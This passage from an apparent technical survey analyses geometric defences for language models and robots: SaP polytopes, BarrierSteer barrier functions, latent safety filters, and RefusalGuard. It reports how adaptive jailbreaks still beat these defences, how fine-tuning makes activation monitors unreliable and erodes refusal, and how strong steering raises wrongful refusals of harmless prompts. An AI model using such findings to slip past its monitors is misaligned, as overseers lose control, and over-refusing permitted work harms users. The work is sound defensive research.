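2. Encode them. A *concept encoder* multiplies the activation z by a matrix, adds a vector and applies ReLU. The result, f(z), has 16,384 features, none of them negative. A training penalty keeps most features near zero so that each one responds to fewer concepts.

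3. Learn the faces. The safe set contains every activation that satisfies φₖ·f(z) ≤ ξₖ for each face k. Training adjusts the encoder, the weights φₖ and the thresholds ξₖ.

4. Steer. If an activation violates an inequality, SaP looks for a nearby activation that satisfies all of them.

The training loss treats the two labels differently. A safe example adds

max(0, m + φₖ·f(z) − ξₖ)

for every face, where m is a chosen margin. An unsafe example adds

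max(0, m − φⱼ·f(z) + ξⱼ)

for only one face j. The loss thus pushes safe examples inside all the faces and each unsafe example outside at least one. The algorithm first assigns an unsafe example to the face it violates most, then moves some examples to other faces they violate, so that a few faces don't do all the work.

SaP steers an activation by taking 100 gradient steps on a loss that combines the distance moved with a penalty for violating the set's inequalities. This approximates finding the closest activation inside the set, but the search can stop outside it, so SaP doesn't strictly enforce the inequalities.

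Chen and colleagues trained SaP on prompts from the three most effective attack methods for each model and tested it on nine methods. The table gives average attack success rates, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, SaP | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, SaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
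| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The average for Qwen2-1.5B does not show that SaP failed against one adaptive attack, which succeeded every time with or without SaP. The other eight attack methods each succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time against SaP, and their average fell from 18.5 to 0.8 per cent. On Llama2-7B, SaP reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 60 to 2 per cent.

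Accuracy at recognising unsafe activations poorly predicted how well a method steered the model. For Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural classifier of similar size labelled 97.3 per cent of test activations correctly, while SaP's polytope labelled 91.2 per cent correctly. But when the classifier was used for steering, attacks still succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time on average, about twenty times the rate with SaP.

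The learned set also appears to exclude many harmless activations. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues made the model output "Sorry" whenever an activation fell outside the polytope. This lowered Ministral-8B's MMLU accuracy from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent. Steering activations into the set avoids most of this drop, presumably because the model usually gives the same answer after a harmless activation is moved.

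Under many attacks, SaP made Ministral-8B in particular produce incoherent text. This text counts as a successful defence because it is harmless, so the attack success rate doesn't show how often the model refused sensibly.

Chen and colleagues say that their work lacks a rigorous theory. They cite a bound on the number of examples needed to learn a polytope with K faces to within an error ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as K/(γ²ε²), where γ is the margin between the classes. It assumes a restricted kind of encoder, a polytope that separates the classes perfectly and a training method that finds it. Perfect separation seems unlikely, since test accuracies were 84 to 91 per cent. Even under these assumptions, the bound would limit only the average error on similar data, not the error on prompts chosen by an attacker.

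### Convexity before and after the encoder

SaP's safe set is a polytope in the space of encoded features. The corresponding set of activations may have a different shape because the encoder is not linear. The activation set is guaranteed to be convex only if the weights φₖ have no negative entries.

Each feature has the form max(0, a·z + b). This is a convex function of z, so its value at an average of two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Adding such functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. If the activations x and y both satisfy an inequality φ·f(z) ≤ ξ, then for every t between 0 and 1

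φ·f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t φ·f(x) + (1 − t) φ·f(y) ≤ ξ.

The whole segment between x and y satisfies the inequality, and the same holds for every face. The set is also a polytope, because φ·f(z) is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one for each choice of active features. With 16,384 features, there can be up to 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ of these functions, so listing the polytope's faces is infeasible.

A negative weight can break the argument. Suppose the activation is a single number z, with features ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). With φ = (−1, −1) and ξ = −1, the inequality becomes −|z| ≤ −1, or |z| ≥ 1. The activations 2 and −2 are in the safe set, but their midpoint, 0, is not. Their feature vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The midpoint of these vectors, (1, 1), satisfies the inequality, but no activation has those features.

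The SaP loss does not restrict the signs of the weights, so an activation between two safe ones is not guaranteed to be safe. Steering also becomes less reliable, because gradient steps can get stuck at a point outside the safe set where every small move increases the loss.

Training could restrict the weights to non-negative numbers, but features could then count only as evidence of harm. A feature for a medical setting, for example, could not offset one for poison.

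### Which side is convex

SaP models the safe side as convex, at least in its feature space, whereas Kezins and colleagues model the harmful side as convex by drawing boxes around known harmful texts. Both sides of the same boundary can be convex only if the boundary is flat.

The proof uses the standard theorem that a flat boundary can separate any two convex sets that share no points. If a set and its complement are both convex and nonempty, such a boundary separates them. Because together they fill the whole space, each contains every point strictly on its own side. Each is therefore a half-space, except that points on the boundary can belong to either.

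The help-desk network's boundary is not flat, so a certificate for the convex hull of the harmful activations (5, 1) and (1, 5) fails at their harmless midpoint, (3, 3), even though the network labels all three points correctly. Kezins and colleagues avoided this problem because the final layers of their classifiers have flat boundaries.

A detector with several faces needs a separate certificate for each one. The points that violate a given face form a half-space in feature space, which is convex, so if all the harmful examples in a group violate the same face, every point in their convex hull does too. Grouping the examples by face would therefore give valid certificates where a single region around all of them could fail.

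Whether the safe or the harmful side is better modeled as an intersection of half-spaces depends on how features combine to make a reply harmful. If any one of several features is enough, the safe side is the intersection, as in SaP. If harm requires several features together, such as a dangerous substance and detailed instructions, the harmful side is the intersection. For instance, if a reply is harmful only when z₁ > 4 and z₂ > 4, the harmful region is convex and the safe region is L-shaped. Real categories of harm may include both cases.

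### Two planes and cones

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) studied how many faces a safe set needs and whether they should be flat. They trained a separate detector for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers. They replaced SaP's concept encoder with a *sparse autoencoder*, which also learns to reconstruct the activation from its features.

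On Qwen3.5-9B, the method ended up with two flat faces for 12 of the 14 categories. Uehara and colleagues report accuracies of 96 to 99 per cent with two faces, except for misinformation, at 94.9 per cent, and one category that has no result for the main version of the model. SaP had needed 20 to 30 faces for all categories together. Two faces worked less well on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, where their accuracy for child abuse was 83.3 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for five faces that started from random directions.

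Some categories may need only one face, but the method cannot choose fewer than two. It groups the harmful examples into clusters and starts with one face per cluster. It chooses the number of clusters with a score that compares them with one another, which requires at least two. In tests by Chen and colleagues on Ministral-8B, a single face was the most accurate option for drug abuse, financial crime and political topics. For such categories, the boundary would be flat in feature space, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests, and both sides would be convex.

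Uehara and colleagues then replaced the flat faces with cones. Each cone has a tip p, an axis w of length 1 and an opening angle θ. It contains a feature vector f if the direction from the tip to f is within θ of the axis:

w·(f − p) > |f − p| cos θ.

At 90 degrees the cosine is zero, so the cone becomes a half-space. Narrower cones are convex regions on the harmful side. The safe set is everything outside all of them, so it is generally not convex. These cones differ from refusal cones, which are sets of directions for steering.

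With one detector for all categories and 36 constraints, cones classified 95.6 per cent of examples correctly and flat faces 94.0 per cent. This difference does not settle which side is convex. Uehara and colleagues attribute it to the lengths of the weight vectors, which varied widely for the flat faces but were all 1 for the cones. A quarter of the cones had also opened to 90 degrees, which made them flat faces.

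These accuracies come from data of the same kind as the training data. Uehara and colleagues did not test adversarial prompts, and they used the regions only to classify activations, not to steer them. In their moderation test of 482 prompts on Qwen2-1.5B, a detector using flat faces raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5 to 89.3 per cent. A detector that does well on familiar data can therefore add little protection to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

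### Control barrier functions

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, allow the boundary of the safe set to curve. The method of that name relies on *control barrier functions*, which engineers use to keep robots and other moving systems in safe states. Such a function b gives every state a number, and a state is safe if its number is at least zero. The controller must ensure that

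(rate of change of b) ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive constant.

Suppose b is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α is 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. The limit falls to zero at the wall. In general, b after time t is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If the system starts outside the set, b is negative and the condition requires it to rise, so the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

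BarrierSteer treats the activations of successive tokens as the path of a moving system. It normally uses four small neural networks b₁ to b₄, which read the activation at layer 20. Training pushes all four values to zero or above for safe activations, and at least one below zero for unsafe ones. The method then merges them into a single smooth function

B(z) = −(1/κ) ln(exp(−κb₁(z)) + … + exp(−κb₄(z))),

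where κ controls how closely B follows the smallest of the four values. B never exceeds that smallest value, so B(z) ≥ 0 implies that all four conditions hold.

Suppose the previous token's activation was y and the current one is z, so the movement is d = z − y. If one of the networks gives a negative value, BarrierSteer looks for the movement u closest to d that satisfies

∇B(z)·u ≥ −αB(z).

The gradient ∇B(z) points in the direction in which B rises fastest. The movements that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, so the closest one has a formula, as in activation capping:

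u = d + [max(0, −αB(z) − ∇B(z)·d) / |∇B(z)|²] ∇B(z).

The steered activation is y + u. Steering requires no search, so it takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 for SaP.

In a one-dimensional example of the rule, B(z) = z, the safe set is z ≥ 0, and α is 0.01. The current activation in each row is −2, so the movement must be at least 0.02.

| Previous activation | Unsteered movement | Steered movement | Steered activation |
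|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| −10 | 8 | 8 | −2 |

Only the first steered activation lies in the safe set. In the last row, the activation is still unsafe, but the rule does not change it because it is already rising fast enough. BarrierSteer limits how activations move from one token to the next, which is weaker than keeping them inside a region.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

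Theorem 1 in the paper by Tran and colleagues states that the update satisfies the barrier condition for B. Under the assumed motion, an activation inside the merged safe set therefore stays inside, and each update multiplies the violation of an activation outside the set by at most e^(−α). The violation shrinks per update by at least about 1 per cent when α is 0.01, 10 per cent when it is 0.1 and 63 per cent when it is 1. The theorem and its use for safety rest on five assumptions, some of them unstated.

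1. The barriers are smooth. This holds by design, because the networks and the merging formula use only smooth functions.

2. Activations move smoothly over a short step, and the difference between two successive activations describes that motion well. Real activations jump from token to token. If the boundary curves, the gradient at one point can misjudge the value of B at the end of the jump.

3. The controller determines the motion. Steering does set the current activation directly, but the model computes the next token's activation afresh. Progress towards the safe set at one token need not carry over to the next.

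4. The gradient is not zero. If it vanishes at an activation where B is negative, no movement satisfies the condition and the formula divides by zero.

5. The barriers capture what people mean by safe text. The inequality holds without this assumption but would then have no bearing on safety.

The last assumption is the hardest to support. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers for most models on about 2.75 million activations, but these came from only 320 harmful behaviours. Tokens from one reply are closely related and all share its label, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent examples.

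Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer does not give a worst-case guarantee and that an activation may still be outside the safe set after one update.

### Attack success and the cost of stronger steering

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer and SaP on 80 HarmBench behaviours held out from training. The standard columns in the table average results over nine attack methods. The adaptive attack adjusts to the defended model.

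| Model | Standard: undefended | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive: undefended | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 24.8% |

Almost none of the standard attacks succeeded against BarrierSteer, but between 1.6 and 53 per cent of adaptive attacks did. The result for Gemma-2-9B is especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. A near-zero success rate on standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who can adapt to it.

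Tran and colleagues found that 63 to 76 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded against SaP. Chen and colleagues, who developed SaP, had reported much lower rates of 2 per cent on Llama2-7B and 14 per cent on Ministral-8B, but 100 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B. Tran and colleagues attribute the differences to their stricter separation of training and test behaviours, but the steering settings also differed. Chen and colleagues had tuned SaP's penalties for each model, whereas Tran and colleagues used the same penalties throughout. They varied one penalty on Gemma-2-9B and found little effect, but did not repeat the test on the other models.

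The choice of steering strength, α, also favours BarrierSteer. Tran and colleagues give α as 0.01 for the main comparison, but the figures for every model except Qwen2-1.5B match their separate results for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time on Gemma-2-9B, slightly more often than against the undefended model. It succeeded 61 per cent of the time on Ministral-8B and 19 per cent on Llama2-7B.

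Stronger steering stops more attacks but does more damage to ordinary use, as the next table shows for Qwen2-1.5B. Wrongful refusals are the share of harmless prompts in the XSTest collection that the model refused.

| Steering strength α | Adaptive attack success | Wrongful refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 62% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 70% | 44% |
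| 1.0 | 3% | 77% | 38% |

A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so part of the improvement at high strengths may come from indiscriminate refusal. Even weak steering reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though MMLU scores did not reflect this loss. Qwen2-1.5B scored 25 per cent on GSM8K without a defence and 13 per cent with BarrierSteer at a strength of 0.01. It also scored 12 or 13 per cent with SaP and with two methods based on fixed directions, so the curved boundary probably did not cause the drop.

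Tran and colleagues also merged 14 barriers, each trained on a different category of harm. On Qwen2-1.5B, the share of harmful replies was 22.8 per cent without steering, 4.7 per cent on average with a single barrier and 0.9 per cent with all 14 merged. They take this as evidence that separately trained barriers work well together.

The low rate of harmful replies at κ = 0.01 may also be due largely to how hard the update pushes the activations. If all 14 barriers equal zero, the merging formula gives B = −100 ln 14, or about −264, so activations exactly on every learned boundary count as deep violations. The update then pushes much harder than the barriers themselves require. With κ = 50, the same calculation gives −0.05, and 7.6 per cent of replies were harmful, which is worse than the average single barrier. Tran and colleagues measured only harmful replies in this experiment, so the effect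 on harmless requests is unknown.

### From one layer to the finished text

Activation capping guarantees an inequality about the activations at the capped layers. SaP could give the same kind of guarantee at layer 20 if a program checked the inequalities after steering and replaced the reply with a refusal whenever one failed. BarrierSteer's theorem gives a condition on movement under a simplified model of how activations change. None of these results covers later layers, which can still turn an activation in the safe set into a harmful word.

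Attention in later layers can also read unsteered activations from earlier in the prompt, because BarrierSteer changes activations only at the positions from which the model generates its reply. A reply can also be harmful as a whole even if every token's activation lies in the safe set. The training labels make this more likely, because they do not identify which part of an unsafe reply was harmful.

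To prove that the text is safe, a developer would need a precise definition of harmful text and a proof that the later layers never produce it from any permitted combination of activations. Existing verification methods cannot prove this for networks this deep. Testing the model on ordinary prompts is not a substitute, because steering can produce activations that no prompt produces on its own, as Mishra and colleagues showed for added vectors. The later layers may therefore receive inputs that never occur in tests without steering. SaP's incoherent replies may be one result.

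## When a certificate in latent space holds for the physical system

Many robot failures are physical events that can be defined precisely, such as a cart leaving its track or a bag spilling its contents, whereas harmful text is hard to define. Robotics researchers can therefore state and prove when a certificate in latent space also holds for the physical system. Accurate predictions in latent space do not guarantee that it holds, because the encoder may have discarded information that safety depends on.

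### Latent safety filters

A robot that relies on cameras has no direct access to its physical *state*, the positions, speeds and other quantities that determine what happens next. A *latent safety filter* works with encoded images instead. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one from four learned parts:

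1. An encoder turns camera images into an activation z.
2. A world model predicts the next activation, z′, from z and an action a.
3. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative if a failure has already happened.
4. A value function V(z) is negative if a failure will happen whatever the robot does.

Before each action, the filter predicts the resulting activation. If V is above a small threshold there, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action that keeps V as high as possible. The value function should satisfy

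V(z) = min(ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)),

which carries each failure back to the states that make it unavoidable. For example, a cart that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop. One metre from a wall, it has not crashed yet, so ℓ is positive, but V is negative. Finding such states is called *reachability analysis*. An exact solution is infeasible in a large latent space, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated V by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

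The first test of the filter used a simulated car with one obstacle, where the exact answer is known. The sign of V was right for 97.6 per cent of states, and 0.3 per cent were unsafe states misclassified as safe. The filter's own actions avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller avoids it. In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, a block fell in 36 per cent of runs without the filter and 20 per cent with it. A real robot arm with a poorly trained policy spilled sweets from an open Skittles bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it.

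The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model mispredicted how the M&Ms bags would move. They say their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

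### Regions of attraction from images

Another method predicts where a robot with a fixed controller will end up. The starting states that lead to the same long-term outcome form that outcome's *region of attraction*. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates these regions from short sequences of black-and-white images. It encodes each sequence as a point in a two- or three-dimensional latent space and divides that space into cells. A learned model predicts where the corners of each cell will move, and a Lipschitz constant determines the error margin around each prediction. The method then builds a graph that links each cell to the cells it may reach. The region for success contains every cell with a path to the successful end state.

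In the table, precision is the share of starts predicted to succeed that did succeed, and recall is the share of successful starts that the method predicted would succeed. All the tasks are simulated.

| Task | Precision, 2 dimensions | Recall, 2 dimensions | Precision, 3 dimensions | Recall, 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid getting up | 91% | 38% | 100% | 73% |
| Cart balancing a pole, state-based controller | 29% | 30% | 100% | 68% |
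| Cart balancing a pole, image-based controller | 73% | 14% | 99% | 73% |
| Two-link arm swinging up | 100% | 49% | 97% | 70% |
| Pendulum | 41% | 88% | 100% | 47% |

With three dimensions, the method's predictions of success were almost always right, but it missed 27 to 53 per cent of the successful starts. With two dimensions, fewer than a third of its predictions of success were right for the first cart. An earlier version that used the true state instead of images reached 86 per cent on that task with two dimensions, so the images or their encoding had lost important information.

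One cell can have paths to both success and failure, although Aladin and colleagues describe the regions as a formal guarantee of the outcome. The method is also sensitive to noise. In three dimensions, noisy images of the humanoid lowered the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.84 to 0.30.

### Two states with one encoding

Suppose the physical state is a pair (x₁, x₂), and the encoder keeps only x₁. Let the true safety of a state be

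h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂,

where negative values are unsafe. The states (0, 0) and (0, 4) have the same encoding, but h is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Any function of the encoding gives them the same value, so a certificate must either reject both or wrongly accept the second.

The states that share an encoding form a *fibre*. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines an activation as safe only if every state on its fibre is safe. If x₂ can take any value, no activation in the example meets this condition.

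Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that such a failure can stay invisible for as long as the system runs. Let x₁ change at a rate u that the controller sets, and let x₂ grow at a rate equal to its own value. The controller sees x₁ = 0 and chooses u = 0. From (0, 0) nothing moves, and h stays at 1. From (0, 0.1), after time t,

h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ,

which turns negative at about t = 3 and then falls without limit. The encoding is 0 throughout both runs. A latent model that predicts "x₁ changes at rate u" makes no error in either, and no monitor that sees only encodings and control inputs can distinguish them, even with a full record of both.

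Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy's *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports a similar problem with a robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when it had only colour images, but lifted it every time when it also had infrared images.

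A linear probe on the encoded colour images classified wax as safe or unsafe with 87 per cent accuracy. That figure understated the problem, because Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed only 22 per cent of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80 per cent for infrared images. They then trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. The filter based on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it tended to act earlier than necessary because it still had no direct measurement of temperature.

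### Conditions for a certificate to transfer

Two kinds of error separate a latent certificate from the physical system, and each costs a margin. Lutkus and colleagues calculated the first, which comes from the latent model's predictions. Let φ be a control barrier function on the latent space, like those in BarrierSteer, with rate α. Suppose the predicted motion of z is wrong by at most γ, and φ has Lipschitz constant L. Then the true system satisfies

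(rate of change of φ) ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

When φ has fallen to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ cannot fall further.

Lutkus and colleagues applied this to two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder keeps their relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. With L = 1, γ = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller's target distance is 5 units. In a simulation with a disturbance that always pushed the vehicles together, they stayed at least 4.5 units apart.

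This result covers only activations whose fibres contain no unsafe state. Mootz and colleagues add a second margin for what the encoder has discarded. They pick a reference state on each fibre and define the *fibre defect* as the largest amount by which h at another reachable state on that fibre falls below h at the reference. Let D be the largest defect on any reachable fibre. Their theorem has three conditions:

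- φ satisfies the barrier condition on the latent model, with finite L and γ.
- D is finite.
- φ(z) never exceeds the true safety of the reference state for z.

If the system starts with φ ≥ −Lγ/α, then at all later times

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The proof uses the facts that φ never falls below −Lγ/α and that the true state is never more than D less safe than a reference state whose safety is at least φ. The true state's safety is therefore at least −Lγ/α − D. Because this bound is negative, it does not guarantee safety. To get a guarantee, the designer has to raise the required value of φ by Lγ/α + D and check that the barrier condition still holds for the stricter boundary.

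The theorem does not require the encoder to preserve the whole state. A certificate can survive the loss of a quantity in any of these cases:

- Safety does not depend on it, so it adds nothing to the defect.
- It settles down by itself. A vibration that dies away, for example, stays within a limited range.
- Its effect on safety is limited. If the loss of safety levels off as x₂ grows, a finite margin covers it.
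- It affects something the encoder keeps. If x₁ changes at rate u + cx₂, the motion of x₁ reveals x₂, although a small c magnifies measurement errors.

No certificate is possible in the earlier example because x₂ is hidden, grows and can reduce safety without limit. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove that a certificate is possible exactly when no part of the state has all three of these properties, provided that the visible part stays bounded and some technical conditions hold. A designer can check this condition from the system's equations before training a controller.

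Even when a certificate exists, the margin can be too large to be useful. In another version of the example, x₁ stays at 0.5 while x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and changes at rate x₁ − ax₂. The latent barrier φ = 1 − x₁ therefore always equals 0.5.

| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Latent reading φ | Lower limit of true safety h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
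| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | none |

### Sixty encoders for a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres to either side. They measured safety as 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres. Their first encoder kept only the pole's angle and angular speed. In two runs with identical encodings throughout, the cart left opposite ends of the track, after 1.8 seconds in one run and 9.0 seconds in the other.

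They then trained 60 encoders to compress the four numbers of the state into two. Half of the encoders were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable from the encoding. In the table, a bound counts as usable if the highest value of φ exceeds the sum of the two margins.

| | Ordinary training | Training that preserves position |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
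| Median estimated fibre defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Choosing encoders by prediction error would have favoured the group with no usable bounds, although the groups' ranges of γ overlapped. The fibre defect separated the groups completely. Safety here never exceeds 1, so a defect of 0.8 uses up most of the available margin.

Mootz and colleagues excluded one ordinarily trained encoder because it let the cart leave the track. The other 59 all kept the cart on the track, so the last row shows what the theorem can establish about them, not how they behaved. The row also depends on the chosen rate, α = 4. At α = 1, only 3 of the 30 position-preserving encoders had a usable bound, and the ordinary ones had none at any rate tested.

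The margins are estimates from sampled runs, so even a usable bound is not a certificate. The encoders also received the physical state as input, and training used the true cart position, but a camera-based system has neither.

### A block that the encoder drops

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian's follow-up, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), uses camera images. A planner steers a ball through a simulated maze where a block may be in the way. The block is visible in the images, but an encoder trained only to predict motion leaves it out of its representation. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same action is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. A filter using this encoder made the same decision in both scenes of every pair.

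Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. The filter then judged both scenes correctly in 10 per cent of pairs. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels raised this to 86 per cent.

All three filters had the same probabilistic guarantee, from a method called *conformal calibration*. The researchers collected the filter's danger scores for 598 known hazards and set the threshold at the 11th lowest. A new hazard drawn in the same way then has at most a 2 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. In tests, each filter let through about 2 per cent of hazards. But the guarantee limits only the average over all hazards, including collisions with walls. The filter that could not see the block let through 15.3 per cent of the hazards the block caused, compared with 2.9 per cent for the filter with its own encoder.

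The lost information also made the filter overcautious. It refused 30 per cent of safe actions, compared with 16 per cent for the filter with its own encoder, and the planner reached 39 per cent of the reachable goals instead of 72 per cent. The guarantee applies to random actions like those in the data. It does not yet cover the actions a planner proposes, which Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave for future work.

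### What a language model would need

To apply the transfer theorem to a language model, a developer would need a measurable safety variable, a model of how activations evolve that has a known error bound, and a bound on what the encoder loses, but only parts of these exist.

Safety variables exist for narrow properties, such as whether a reply contains a particular string. For harm in general, researchers use another classifier. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) defines failure as a score above 0.5 from an offensive-language classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The paper also uses this classifier to judge whether steering worked, so its evaluation cannot reveal harms the classifier misses.

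The language model is itself an exact model of its activations. If it always outputs the most likely token, its stored results for all earlier tokens determine what it computes next. But these results grow with every token, so Karnik and Bansal replace them with the last token's activation at one layer and learn a value function on that. Neither this method nor the one-step approximation of Tran and colleagues gives a value for γ. In a conversation, the next activations also depend on what the user writes, which the language model does not determine.

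The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues about distinct prompts implies that each fibre almost surely contains a single prompt, but this does not establish that the encoder's loss is zero. If a harmful and a harmless prompt have very close activations, a barrier with a finite Lipschitz constant must take nearly the same value at both, much as if they shared a fibre. A useful bound would limit how much harm can vary between nearby activations, which the theorem does not do.

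Even a perfect encoder of the text would miss some differences that matter. A toxicologist and a poisoner can send the same question, which produces the same activation, but answering them has different consequences. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian note that a second encoder can recover information the first one drops, but not information missing from the input. If the safety variable measures consequences, the fibre defect therefore depends on both the encoder and the information the model receives about its users.

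## Whether regions stay in place under fine-tuning, new data and deliberate pressure

A certificate about a region of latent space holds for one encoder. Developers often change the encoder after release, for example by fine-tuning it for a new customer, and the same coordinates can then correspond to different inputs.

### How an update invalidates a certificate

Suppose the help desk fine-tunes its network on product questions, and the update halves the first coordinate of every activation but leaves the final layer unchanged. The harmless region is still the square with sides of 4, and the proof about the triangle inside it is still correct, but different messages now produce those points. The threat that used to map to (5, 1) now maps to (2.5, 1), which is inside the square, so the network labels it harmless.

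An update can make a separate monitor fail even if the model's behaviour stays the same, because the next layer may undo the change to the representation z that the monitor reads. Suppose the monitor flags a message when w·z > 4, with w = (1, 0), and the update turns z into Mz, where M halves the first coordinate. A message that scored 5 now scores 2.5 and is no longer flagged. Changing the monitor's weights to (Mᵀ)⁻¹w = (2, 0) restores the score of 5.

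If the final layer stays the same, an input keeps its label after any update that moves its activation by less than the margin. A guarantee would need a limit on that movement for every input, not just for a sample.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained monitors on the activations of several language models, then tested them after routine updates to the models. Most still worked after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Monitors for private information degraded most, while those that detect whether a model is refusing or complying stayed comparatively reliable.

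### Movement of the refusal directions

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) uses two main measurements of how fine-tuning affects refusal cones, the sets of directions that influence whether a model refuses. It first finds k orthogonal directions that span the original model's cone and places them in the columns of a matrix B₀.

The first, *alignment*, uses the original directions throughout. It is the cosine of the angle between a harmful prompt's activation h and its projection onto their span, which simplifies to |B₀ᵀh| / |h|. The second, *cone drift*, compares B₀ with the directions Bₜ that the same procedure finds after fine-tuning:

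drift = 1 − (sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀBₜ) / k.

The singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Drift is therefore 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are at right angles.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Both fine-tuned versions keep the model's weights frozen and learn small edits to its activations. RefusalGuard adds a penalty for edits that move activations within the original refusal subspace.

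| | Before fine-tuning | After, no penalty | After, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Cone drift | 0 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

If all the angles were equal, a drift of 0.31 would mean a rotation of about 46 degrees, and a drift of 0.11 a rotation of about 27 degrees. The activations also became less evenly spread over the cone's directions. The largest coordinate's average share rose from 31 to 53 per cent without the penalty, and to 35 per cent under RefusalGuard.

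These runs differ only in the penalty, so they isolate its effect. Making the penalty five times stronger brought attack success back to 7 per cent. The penalty also lowered the score on ordinary tasks, from 0.781 without it to 0.772 with it and 0.749 with the stronger version.

In a harsher test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B succeeded 68 to 75 per cent of the time after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights, and at most 3 per cent with RefusalGuard. However, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 9 to 10 points lower with RefusalGuard than with LoRA.

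Harmless training data also weakened refusal. After LoRA training on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, 35 to 37 per cent of harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. RefusalGuard reduced this to between 3.5 and 4.8 per cent but lowered accuracy on the new task by about 2 points. This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty less well than the one in the table, because LoRA both lacks the penalty and changes the weights.

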